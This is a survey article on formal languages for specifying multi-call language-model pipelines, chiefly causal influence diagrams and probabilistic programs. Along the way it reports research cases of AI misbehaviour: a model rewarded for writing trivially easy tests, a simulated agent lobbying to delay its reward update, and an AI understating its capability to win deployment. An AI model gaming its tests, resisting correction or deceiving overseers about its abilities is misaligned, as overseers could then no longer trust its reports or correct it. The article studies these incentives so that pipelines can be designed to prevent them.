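# Formal specification languages for multi-call language model pipelines and agents

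## Multi-call pipelines and what it means to specify one

A large language model takes in text and returns text. Many AI systems use a program that sends the model several requests, puts the text of one reply into the next request, runs tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, and sometimes repeats the cycle until some condition holds. A *call* is one request and its reply. A *pipeline* is a program that makes several calls and passes results between them, and its *scaffold* is the ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, loops, and stops.

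A *specification* of a pipeline states, in a language with fixed meaning, what the pipeline is or what it must do. Pipelines are harder to specify than conventional software because they rely mainly on model calls whose results nobody can predict exactly. Researchers have adapted several formal languages for this purpose, most of them older than language models.

### From a chain to a loop

The simplest pipeline is a fixed chain of two calls. The first call writes an outline, code checks that the outline has the required headings, and the second call writes the document from it. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* classifies such a chain as a workflow, meaning a system whose code sets the path in advance. Some workflows let the model decide more. A call may sort the input into a category, which the code uses to choose a branch. Or a call may write a list of subtasks, each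 of which the code sends to another call, so the number of calls isn't known before the run.

In an *agent*, the model's output chooses the next action, usually in a loop with tools. Liu (2026), in *$\lambda_A$*, a small formal language for agents, breaks one turn of the loop into seven steps:

1. Think: send the current state to the model and receive text.
2. Parse: extract an action from the text.
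3. Route: look up the tool that the action names.
4. Invoke: run the tool.
5. Observe: turn the tool's result into text.
6. Update: write a summary to memory.
7. Check: stop if the action was "terminate"; otherwise add the result to the state and go round again.

Only the thinking step calls the model. The other steps are ordinary code, but the tool step can use services outside the program, such as a web search that may return different pages for the same query on different days.

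The best evidence on how real systems spread over this range comes from *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Agentless runs a fixed sequence (locate the bug, write repairs, rank them) with no feedback between stages. Moatless Tools runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many branches of actions and passes scores back up the tree to guide later attempts. Seven agents rely mainly on a plain loop of reasoning and acting, known as ReAct, and 11 combine more than one kind of loop. The sample leaves out closed products and covers agents released between June 2023 and March 2025, so the proportions may have shifted. Still, a language that could describe only chains, or only a single loop, could not describe most of these systems.

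The range has since widened. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run a JavaScript file whose functions start and coordinate other agents. Claude can also choose which model each agent uses.

### Fixed code, random replies

Names for the surrounding code vary. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before a run, such as the system prompt and tool definitions, and "harness" for the code that executes it. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because running systems keep rebuilding their prompts and tool lists. The paper therefore calls the whole layer the "harness", though "scaffold" serves equally well.

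The layer makes a large difference to results. Gertler and colleagues note that the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile. That comparison did not control for the amount of computation, which may explain some of the gap. A tighter comparison used the same model on the same 169 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and changed one package of scaffold settings. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. A description that names only the model therefore omits much of what determines the outcome.

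The scaffold is, for most purposes, deterministic: given the same replies and the same tool results, it builds the same prompts and takes the same branches. The calls are random. Write $M(r \mid p)$ for the probability that the model returns reply $r$ to prompt $p$. Suppose the scaffold turns an input $x$ into a prompt $p_1$, then turns $x$ and the reply $r_1$ into a prompt $p_2$, and so on for $n$ calls. If each reply depends on nothing but its prompt, the probability of a run is

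$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid x) = M(r_1 \mid p_1) \cdot M(r_2 \mid p_2) \cdots M(r_n \mid p_n).$$

Each $p_i$ in this product comes from code that we can read, while each $M$ comes from a model whose distribution we can sample but cannot usefully write down.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a version of this separation for their own small programming language for agents. They compare two ways of running a program. In the first, the model draws a reply at each call. In the second, a deterministic interpreter runs the program with an *oracle*, a rule drawn before the program starts that fixes the model's replies. Both give the same distribution over results, so all the randomness can move into a single draw at the beginning. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. For a developer, the practical counterpart of the oracle is a stored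 log of replies and tool results, which lets the scaffold replay a run exactly.

A model's output can vary even with the server's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0. At that setting, the server always picks the most probable next token (a word or a fragment of one). For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one open-weight model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

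The cause is the server, which processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions matched, but in a speed test on a smaller model the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. Liu treats each call at temperature 0 as a function from text to text. That is a fair simplification on a server built for it but false on most others, so treating calls as random draws is the safer default.

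### Ought's recipes

*Factored cognition*, a line of alignment research, builds pipelines by splitting a hard question into small, mostly independent subtasks, each handled by a separate call or person. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation's project page on the idea, motivates it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own. Each copy may delegate to 100 more copies in the same way, and so on. The aim is to work out which questions such a tree of short efforts could answer.

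Breaking a system's reasoning into steps that a human can understand is appealing for safety because people can supervise the system by checking each step, instead of judging only the final answer. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) call a program that lays out such a decomposition a *recipe* in *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial from Ought. Their recipes are short Python programs that use the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source library. ICE saves a trace of each run, so a developer can open any step and read the exact prompt and reply. The same recipe can run with either a model or a person at a keyboard supplying the answers, since it needs only text back.

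Their best-known pattern is recursive question-answering. Stripped to its core, with the sub-questions running one after another instead of in parallel, it looks like this:

```
def solve(question, depth):
    notes = []
    if depth > 0:
        reply = call("List 2 to 5 questions that would help with: " + question)
        for sub in lines(reply):
            notes.append((sub, solve(sub, depth - 1)))
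    return call("Using these notes: " + show(notes) + " answer: " + question)
```

At depth 0 the recipe makes one call and returns the answer. At depth 1 one call lists sub-questions, one call answers each of them, and a last call answers the original question with those answers in its prompt. In general, if every question yields $k$ sub-questions, the number of calls is

$$N(0) = 1, \qquad N(d) = 2 + k\,N(d-1).$$

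With $k = 5$ that makes 7 calls at depth 1 and 37 at depth 2.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues ran the full version on the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition. At depth 0, the answer was an unqualified claim that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. At depth 1 it described the evidence as mixed, and at depth 2 as inconclusive. The answer grew more cautious with depth, but these are single outputs from a 2022 model. They don't show whether it also grew more accurate, since mistakes in sub-answers can accumulate as depth increases.

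### What a formal language adds

The recipe already comes with two descriptions. Its code fixes what the scaffold does, and its prompts state in English what each call should do. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that English is a weak basis for engineering because it invites ambiguous requests. In one of their examples, a user wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out those details and gets the flight time from Italy to France. Ambiguity is a bigger problem in pipelines, because nobody can state exactly what the whole pipeline should do without an exact statement of what each component should do.

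A formal language has a *syntax*, which settles what counts as a well-formed expression, and a *semantics*, the rule that assigns each expression its meaning. Liu's language gives a compact illustration. Its syntax includes the expression $\mathbf{fix}_n\, e$, a loop that runs the body $e$ at most $n$ times. Write $L_n$ for that loop, for short. The semantics of the language then fixes the result of running it on an input $v$:

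$$L_0(v) = v$$

$$L_n(v) = e(L_{n-1})(v) \qquad (n > 0)$$

A loop with no rounds left returns its input $v$. A loop with $n$ rounds left runs the body once on $v$ and also passes it $L_{n-1}$, a copy of the loop with $n-1$ rounds left, which the body can use to run another round. From these rules Liu proves that the loop stops within $n$ rounds, provided that every call and every tool eventually returns. The explicit rules also expose a slip in Liu's informal overview, which describes a loop with a limit of zero as stuck, although under the rules it returns its input.

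The other ingredient is a relation between systems and properties, written $S \models \varphi$ and read "system $S$ satisfies property $\varphi$". Once the semantics is defined, such a claim is true or false regardless of who reads it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign for an agent's plan that meets a safety property.

The property "at depth 2, the recipe makes at most 37 calls" is false, because the loop starts a sub-answer for every line of the model's reply, and a ten-line reply produces ten. Someone who read only the English prompt would probably accept the property, since the prompt asks for at most five sub-questions. If the code kept only the first five lines of each reply, the property would hold whatever the model returned.

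Python has a syntax and a semantics too, but it leaves the meaning of `call` open. A formal account of a pipeline has to define it. The reply could be any string, a draw from a distribution, a value of some declared form, or a decision meant to increase a reward. Much of the difference between the languages comes from this choice.

### The test-then-code pipeline

A comparison needs a common object, and a pipeline of two calls is enough. Call 1 writes tests $T$ for a programming task $Q$. Call 2 writes code $C$, and the scaffold judges the code by running the tests:

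```
T = call("Write tests for this task: " + Q)
C = call("Write code for this task: " + Q + " The tests are: " + T)
passed = run(C, T)
return C, passed
```

Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement of what a task should achieve from a *solution specification*, which tells a user how to check the result. For conventional software, the solution specification is usually a set of tests. Here a person writes the statement $Q$ and a model call generates the check $T$, so the pipeline judges the model's code by a check that the model also wrote.

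That arrangement comes from an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. The code then earned reward for each of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very simple, and so easy to pass. Reward went up while the code did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

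The running example keeps the structure and simplifies the quantities. Tests are either weak or thorough, and both kinds are valid. Valid tests earn a reward of 1, and code earns a further 1 if it passes them and nothing if it fails. Code passes weak tests with probability 0.95 and thorough tests with probability 0.6. These numbers are made up for illustration and don't correspond to anything Farquhar and colleagues measured.

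| Tests from call 1 | Reward for valid tests | Probability that the code passes | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The table does not show how often passing code is correct. Weak tests let more code through, and some of the extra code will be wrong. How much is wrong is a separate quantity, which a description of the pipeline may or may not include.

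### Three uses of a specification

*Incentive analysis* determines what a component would gain by doing something. If training rewards call 1 for the total, writing weak tests increases its reward by 0.35 on average. If training rewards it only for valid tests, both kinds earn 1, so call 1 gains nothing by writing weak ones. The analysis requires a description of which reward reaches which call, and it can be done before anyone runs the system. Only experiments can show whether a trained model acts on the incentive, and the experiment with Gemini is evidence that one did.

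*Testing* estimates how often the pipeline fails. A developer runs it on, say, 1,000 tasks and counts the cases in which the code passed $T$ but failed a better set of tests. This tests the whole pipeline, whereas $T$ tests only one piece of code inside it. The resulting failure rate applies to those tasks, that model and that scaffold. A failure that never occurred in 1,000 runs could still occur in the next one. The rate also may not hold for a new scaffold, because changing only the scaffold can change scores substantially.

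*Verification* means checking whether the pipeline can fail at all, under stated assumptions. The four lines above guarantee that the pipeline never returns code without first running it against $T$, whatever the two replies are, because `run` comes before `return` on the only path through the program. A stronger property, that `passed` is true only if $C$ really passes $T$, also requires the assumption that $C$, which a model wrote, cannot tamper with the test runner. The property that most users care about, that $C$ solves $Q$, cannot be proved from the scaffold alone. A proof would need some assumption about what the calls return, and someone would have to find out whether that assumption is true.

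Formalisms differ in how they represent a pipeline. A causal influence diagram represents it as a graph of chance events, decisions and the utilities that the decisions serve. A probabilistic program represents it as a distribution over runs, and a typed program as a composition of functions whose inputs and outputs have declared types. A system of contracts represents it as a set of steps, each of which must produce a stated result if its inputs meet a stated condition. Temporal logic over traces represents it as a set of possible runs, each of which either obeys a rule or breaks it.

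## Causal influence diagrams as descriptions of incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) of a pipeline contains its variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, the information available to each decision, and the rewards that the decisions serve. It leaves out most of what the pipeline's code contains, including the prompts and parsers, and it usually leaves out the probabilities too.

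The argument for leaving out so much detail is that many safety questions about capable systems concern what optimisation favours. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) accept that a system's behaviour depends on details such as its training algorithm, but argue that these details can obscure patterns common to every system with the same design. Suppose that manipulating a user would earn reward. A weak optimiser may never discover this, in which case tests would not reveal the problem. A stronger one is more likely to discover it. The same diagram describes both systems, and a designer can inspect its arrows before training either.

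If a system earns reward when its prediction of a share price comes true, and traders read its predictions, a forecast that the company will collapse could cause the collapse and earn full reward. In a causal influence diagram of this system, a path runs from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use such a diagram to check a proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, in which a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they read it, the reward is always 0; otherwise, the reward depends on accuracy. Each case breaks the path at a different arrow, so the system can never earn reward by changing the world.

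Everitt, Kumar and colleagues grant that a deployed model's utility is "a kind of fiction", since the model receives no reward. They argue that this fiction still predicts the model's behaviour, because the model acts as if it were optimising the reward from training. Whether language models act this way is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the diagram alone.

### Adding decisions to a causal model

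The arrows get their exact meaning from a *structural causal model*. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it by four ingredients:

- the *endogenous* variables, which the model explains;
- one *exogenous* variable for each of them, standing for everything the model leaves out;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its exogenous variable;
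- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness is in the exogenous variables, just as all the randomness in the LLMbda calculus is in its oracle. An *intervention* $do(X = x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. It can change variables downstream of $X$ but none upstream.

A CID is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node: *structure* nodes (or chance nodes) for the environment, *decision* nodes, and *utility* nodes, which have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, meaning that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) adds a distribution over the exogenous variables and a function for every node except the decisions. A *policy* supplies the functions for the decisions, which turns the SCIM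 into an ordinary structural causal model. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

For the test-then-code pipeline, let the tests $T$ be the decision and treat call 2 as part of the environment. The structure nodes are the task $Q$, the code $C$, the test result $R$, and two variables that are not in the scaffold: $W$, the weaknesses of the model behind call 2, and $K$, whether the code really solves the task. The utility nodes are $U_1$, the reward for valid tests, and $U_2$, the reward for passing code.

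```
Q        -> T     (information link: call 1 reads the task)
Q, T, W  -> C
T, C     -> R
Q, C     -> K
Q, T     -> U1
R        -> U2
```

A small SCIM on this graph reproduces the made-up numbers from the running example. The exogenous variable for $C$ is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100. If it is 60 or less, the code is robust and passes both kinds of test. If it is from 61 to 95, the code is shallow and passes only weak tests. If it is above 95, the code is broken and fails both. All tests are valid, so $U_1 = 1$.

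When training rewards call 1 for the whole episode ($U_1 + U_2$), its only optimal policy is to write weak tests, which gives a total reward of 1.95 instead of 1.6. Rewarding call 1 only for its own step removes $U_2$ from its utilities, and so removes the incentive to write weak tests.

### What one variable reveals about another

Some incentives depend on whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another, given what the decision-maker already knows. *d-separation* is a way to determine this from the arrows alone. It uses three patterns, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate with a fitness tracker and a burglar alarm.

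- **Chain.** Physical activity determines the step count, which determines an estimate of walking distance. The estimate carries information about activity, but none beyond the step count. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
- **Fork.** Physical activity affects both the step count and fitness. The step count says something about fitness until we know the activity itself. Again, knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
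- **Collider.** A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm. The two causes are independent, so this path starts out blocked. Hearing the alarm opens it, since news of an earthquake then makes a burglar less likely. A phone call from the security company, which the alarm triggers, opens it too.

A set of known variables d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. $X$ and $Y$ are then independent given that set in every model with that graph. Otherwise $X$ and $Y$ are *d-connected*, and they are dependent given that set in at least one such model.

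The pipeline contains a collider at $C$. The coder's weak spots are independent of the task, but they become informative about it once someone sees the code, because bad code could come from either a hard task or a weak coder.

### Four incentives and their criteria

Everitt, Carey and colleagues define four incentives and prove a graphical criterion for each, for diagrams with one decision $D$.

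| Incentive on $X$ | Meaning | The graph admits it when |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Seeing $X$ before deciding raises the best attainable utility | After adding the link $X \to D$, $X$ is d-connected to a utility downstream of $D$, given $D$ and its other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on $X$ | A directed path runs from $X$ to $D$ in the minimal reduction |
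| Value of control | Choosing the function for $X$ as well would raise the best attainable utility | A directed path runs from $X$ to a utility in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects utility by way of $X$ | A directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility |

The *minimal reduction* is the graph without the information links that fail the d-connection test in the first row. An optimal policy can ignore those links.

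The difference between information and response matters in one of the paper's examples, where a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. An optimal predictor can therefore ignore gender but not high school. This leaves a path from race to the prediction, so every optimal predictor responds to race.

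Race has no value of information here, because the school already provides any useful information that race would. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears, but the predictor would then benefit from access to race.

A system that recommends posts to maximise clicks illustrates the difference between the two kinds of control. The system would benefit from setting a user's original opinions, so these have value of control, but its decisions cannot affect them. It can influence the opinions the user forms after reading the posts, and these lie on a path to clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. The paper's remedy is to reward *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions.

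The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a nested counterfactual. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the total utility if $X$ took that value while everything else followed from the actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given the decision's observations $pa$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid pa\,]$$

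for some alternative decision $d$. In the pipeline with the whole-episode reward, the optimal policy writes weak tests and earns 1.95. Keep the weak tests but let the test result $R$ come out as it would have with thorough ones, and the expected total falls to 1.6. Call 1 therefore has an instrumental control incentive on $R$.

The code $C$ also lies on a path from $T$ to $U_2$, but in this SCIM its quality doesn't depend on the tests. Swapping in the code that thorough tests would have produced changes nothing, so there is no such incentive on $C$. There would be one in a SCIM with the same graph where a coder who sees thorough tests writes broken code only 1% of the time, because the swap would then raise the expected total from 1.95 to 1.99.

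The criteria therefore test whether a graph *admits* an incentive, meaning that at least one SCIM compatible with the graph has that incentive. They are *sound*, meaning that if the required path is missing, no compatible SCIM has the incentive, whatever its probabilities. They are also *complete*, meaning that if the path is present, at least one compatible SCIM has the incentive, though others may not.

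Soundness is easy to see for instrumental control. If no path runs from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision does not affect $X$. If no path runs from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ does not affect the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can overestimate incentives. They reply that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and that a similar result probably holds for incentives. The claim about incentives is a conjecture, and even if it is true, it would also cover incentives too small to matter.

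Applied to every variable in the pipeline, the criteria give the following results.

| Variable | Call 1 earns $U_1 + U_2$ | Call 1 earns $U_1$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Task $Q$ | Information, response, control | Information, response, control |
| Coder's weak spots $W$ | Information, control | None |
| Code $C$ | Control, instrumental control | None |
| Test result $R$ | Control, instrumental control | None |
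| Code solves the task $K$ | None | None |

The row for $W$ is easy to miss when reading the code. If call 1 shares in the reward for passing code, it could benefit from knowing the coder's weaknesses, since it could then avoid testing them. The own-step reward removes that benefit along with the rest, but it doesn't give call 1 a reason to write thorough tests, and its tests still affect $R$.

The last row shows that neither scheme rewards correctness, because the trainer doesn't observe $K$. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses CIDs to study this problem in general. In its example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same reports but no record of sunshine, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the training reward.

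An honest model would report its own best guess about the sunshine, while another model could give whatever answer the evaluators would judge true, and the two might behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem concerns agents that act optimally under every change in the environment, so greater capability does not remove the problem.

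### Debate, amplification and AI services

Several safety proposals are themselves multi-call pipelines, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw them as CIDs. In *debate*, two systems propose answers to a user's question and then argue for them in turn. The user picks the winner, who earns the reward. Statements affect the rewards only through the user's judgment. If we fix one debater's policy and apply the criterion to a statement by the other, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that judgment. Debate works only if true answers tend to persuade the user, but this depends on the function at the judgment node, which the graph's arrows don't specify.

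*Iterated distillation and amplification* is closer to factored cognition. A weaker system answers simpler sub-questions, the user combines the answers into an estimate $\hat{A}$ of the answer to the hard question, and a stronger system trains on $\hat{A}$ as if it were correct. The stronger system then answers the sub-questions in the next round. As in other supervised learning, the system in training doesn't produce the label, so there is no causal path from its answer to $\hat{A}$.

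The diagram represents the weaker system as part of the environment. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues considered giving the earlier systems their own decisions and utilities, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. That choice is reasonable for comparing broad proposals, which was their purpose. But in a recipe like Ought's recursive question-answering, the sub-calls are most of the system, and a diagram that treats them as part of the environment cannot describe their incentives.

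Eric Drexler's *comprehensive AI services* is a proposal for large collections of narrow services, such as one that models the world and another that plans. Its diagram gives each service its own decision and utility, and one service's output feeds into another. It resembles an ordinary pipeline more than the other two, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues concede the most about it. They can treat each service as an agent, but the system as a whole doesn't fit that view naturally.

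### Separate rewards and mistaken beliefs

A *multi-agent influence diagram* assigns every decision and every utility to a particular agent. An agent's policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give it higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. A set of policies, one for each agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the rest.

Suppose call 1 earns $U_1$, call 2 earns $U_2$, and the pass rates of 0.95 and 0.6 are the best call 2 can achieve. Call 1 earns 1 whatever it writes, so there is an equilibrium with weak tests, in which call 2 earns 0.95, and another with thorough tests, in which call 2 earns 0.6. Giving the calls separate rewards removes the incentive to write weak tests, but equilibrium analysis then doesn't determine which tests call 1 will write.

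These diagrams normally assume all agents know which game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop that assumption. In their example, an AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It reports its capability level to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The AI's utility is 1 if the human deploys it and -1 if not. The human's utility is 1 for deploying an honest system, -5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for refusing.

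The human can see the AI's true capability, so honesty is the AI's best response. But the AI wrongly believes that the human sees only its report and is looking for dangerous capabilities, gaining 1 from deploying a weak system and losing 5 from deploying a strong one. In the game the AI imagines, always reporting low capability benefits it. The human would still deploy on a low report, since the expected payoff of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ is above the 0 from not deploying. In the real game, a highly capable AI understates its ability, and the human notices and does not deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game.

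Foxabbott and colleagues' extended diagrams give each agent a probability distribution over possible games. Each game also specifies the agents' beliefs, so beliefs about beliefs can nest to any depth. Nash equilibria still exist under standard conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider them unrealistic when agents' beliefs conflict. They propose working out best responses from the deepest level of belief upwards. A scaffold could create the same kind of conflict if its prompt gave a model call false information about what the grader can see.

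Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) find in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited, partly because researchers have trouble understanding and implementing the models.

### What the arrows leave out

The four criteria cover a single decision, but a pipeline may have dozens. The usual approach is to study one decision at a time and fix the policies of the others, as the running example does with call 2. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for an agent acting over many steps, using the policy the agent expects to follow later. It then trains the agent only on effects that bypass a sensitive variable, such as a user's political beliefs. This leaves the agent with no incentive to control that variable, though it may still change it as a side effect.

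van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, handle several decisions at once, but only for value of information. Their theorem requires the diagram to be *soluble*: it must be possible to choose the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules the earlier decisions followed. If both calls are decisions that share the total reward, the test-then-code pipeline qualifies, because call 2 sees the task and the tests. But suppose a developer hides the tests so that call 2 can't tailor its code to them. The best way to write code then depends on how call 1 usually writes tests, and the theorem no longer applies.

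The theorem also excludes the value of seeing an earlier decision, for which the criterion can give false positives. Most calls in a pipeline read the output of earlier calls, so the theorem doesn't apply to most of the pipeline's information links. van Merwijk and colleagues leave instrumental control and multi-agent diagrams to future work.

A related proposal, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), builds large models out of small ones. A model can have open inputs, which have no distribution attached and which another model's output can fill. A model of call 2 could then leave $Q$ and $T$ open until it is joined to a model of call 1. The definitions so far cover only one agent.

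**A known graph.** Someone has to draw the graph, and a wrong one can give a false guarantee. Everitt, Carey and colleagues respond that the causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. This argument is stronger for pipelines than for most systems, since the scaffold's code shows which output goes into which prompt. But the code doesn't show every influence. If one model makes both calls, rewarding call 2 also changes the weights used to write the tests, and the diagram above has no arrow for that effect. When the structure is uncertain, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible graphs.

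In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model agent draws a CID of its task, uses it to guide its actions, and refines it after each interaction. This may encourage safer reasoning, but the theorems guarantee nothing if the model draws the wrong graph. Graphs that change during a run are a harder problem, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues list among the weaknesses of causal diagrams.

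Everitt, Carey and colleagues also acknowledge that the criteria can't compare the strength of two incentives. The graph is the same whether weak tests earn an extra 0.35 or 0.001. They present this limitation as a tradeoff for reaching conclusions without knowing the quantities. The tradeoff is reasonable early in a design but poor when every available design has some undesirable path.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, found a case in which different agents have the same diagram, and the arrows do not show the one difference that matters. A simulated agent runs a car factory. At first it gets twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. After six steps, people update its reward to penalize petrol cars. The agent can delay the update by spending some of its resources on lobbying.

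Holtman compared an ordinary agent with one that has a *safety layer*. When the update arrives, the layer adds a balancing term to the reward, equal to the future utility that the agent would otherwise lose. Holtman ran both agents at eight levels of lobbying power. The ordinary agent lobbied at every level above zero, and at the highest level the update never came. The agent with the layer never lobbied. (In a second simulated world, the layer suppressed lobbying only partly.)

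Holtman's best CID of the agent with the safety layer is also a perfect CID of the ordinary agent. The balancing term changes the formula inside the reward nodes but not the arrows, so any conclusion based only on the arrows must be the same for both agents. Holtman said that work on a diagram that could distinguish the two agents was ongoing.

The same trick works on the test-then-code pipeline. The designer can add an arrow from $T$ to $U_2$ and subtract the usual pass rate for the chosen kind of test (0.95 for weak tests, 0.6 for thorough ones) from the reward for passing code. Call 1's expected total reward is then 1 for either kind of test, so it has no incentive to prefer weak tests. The new graph also fits the original reward, which does not use the extra arrow, so distinguishing the two rewards requires the functions in the SCIM. The designer writes the reward formula, but the pass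 rates must be measured by running the calls.

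## Probabilistic programs as descriptions of a distribution over runs

A probabilistic program includes the pass rates that a causal influence diagram leaves out. It is an ordinary program with random choices, so it assigns a probability to each of its possible runs. A pipeline already has this form because its calls are random draws. For example, Garby and colleagues' semantics for the LLMbda calculus labels each run with the list of replies drawn and their joint probability.

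The best argument for this view is that it explains many scaffolding techniques with one idea. Retrying until a check passes, voting over several answers and filtering with a verifier are all operations on a distribution over runs that estimate which runs are probable given some requirement, such as a passing test. Programs can also easily describe structure that changes during a run, such as a loop whose length depends on a reply, which is hard to draw as a fixed causal diagram.

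### Sampling and conditioning

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made this argument early. It uses the term *cascade* for a probabilistic program whose random variables include strings drawn from a language model. A cascade needs a `sample` operation, which draws a reply, and an `observe` operation, which fixes a value instead of drawing it and multiplies the weight of the run by the probability of that value.

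In *chain of thought*, the model writes out some reasoning $H$ before its answer $A$. A verifier adds a third line:

```
H = sample("Think step by step about: " + Q)
A = sample("Question: " + Q + " Reasoning: " + H + " Answer: ")
observe("correct", "Judge this reasoning and answer: " + Q + H + A)
```

The first two lines define the joint distribution $p(H, A \mid Q) = p(H \mid Q)\,p(A \mid Q, H)$. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every possible piece of reasoning:

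$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_H p(H \mid Q)\,p(A \mid Q, H).$$

Summing over all strings is impossible, so a common approximation is to sample several values of $H$ and take the most frequent answer. Including the third line multiplies each term by $p(V = \text{correct} \mid Q, H, A)$, where $V$ is the verdict, so reasoning that the verifier would probably reject gets less weight.

Retrying until a pass/fail check succeeds is *rejection sampling*, which draws exactly from the distribution of runs that pass. *Importance sampling* completes a fixed number of runs and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ runs, corresponds less closely to conditioning. With graded scores and a large $n$, it returns only the top-scoring outputs, whereas conditioning would still sometimes return lower-scoring ones.

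Dohan and colleagues tested only rejection sampling, on a game of twenty questions between two copies of a 2022 model. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer write the pipeline once and then choose voting, importance sampling or a third method (described below) as a runtime setting. In this language, model calls serve as `sample`. A statement called `factor` adds any number to the logarithm of the run's weight, and adding $-\infty$ rules the run out.

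In one demonstration, five runs each produced a Python function for the centred hexagonal numbers. Three used the same wrong formula, so a majority vote would have chosen it. After a judge model and a code style checker scored the functions, the one correct function had a probability of 0.99988.

### Keeping the runs that pass

The test-then-code pipeline becomes a probabilistic program with one condition:

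```
T = sample("Write tests for this task: " + Q)
C = sample("Write code for this task: " + Q + " The tests are: " + T)
observe(run(C, T) == "pass")
```

Without the last line, the program defines $p(T \mid Q)\,p(C \mid Q, T)$. Suppose call 1 is equally likely to write weak or thorough tests, and the code passes them with probability 0.95 or 0.6, as before. Among the runs that pass, the share with weak tests is

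$$p(\text{weak} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61.$$

The share rises from 0.50 to 0.61 solely because code passes weak tests more often, so the filter keeps a larger fraction of the runs that contain them. Both calls behave as before, and the model contains no agent and no utility.

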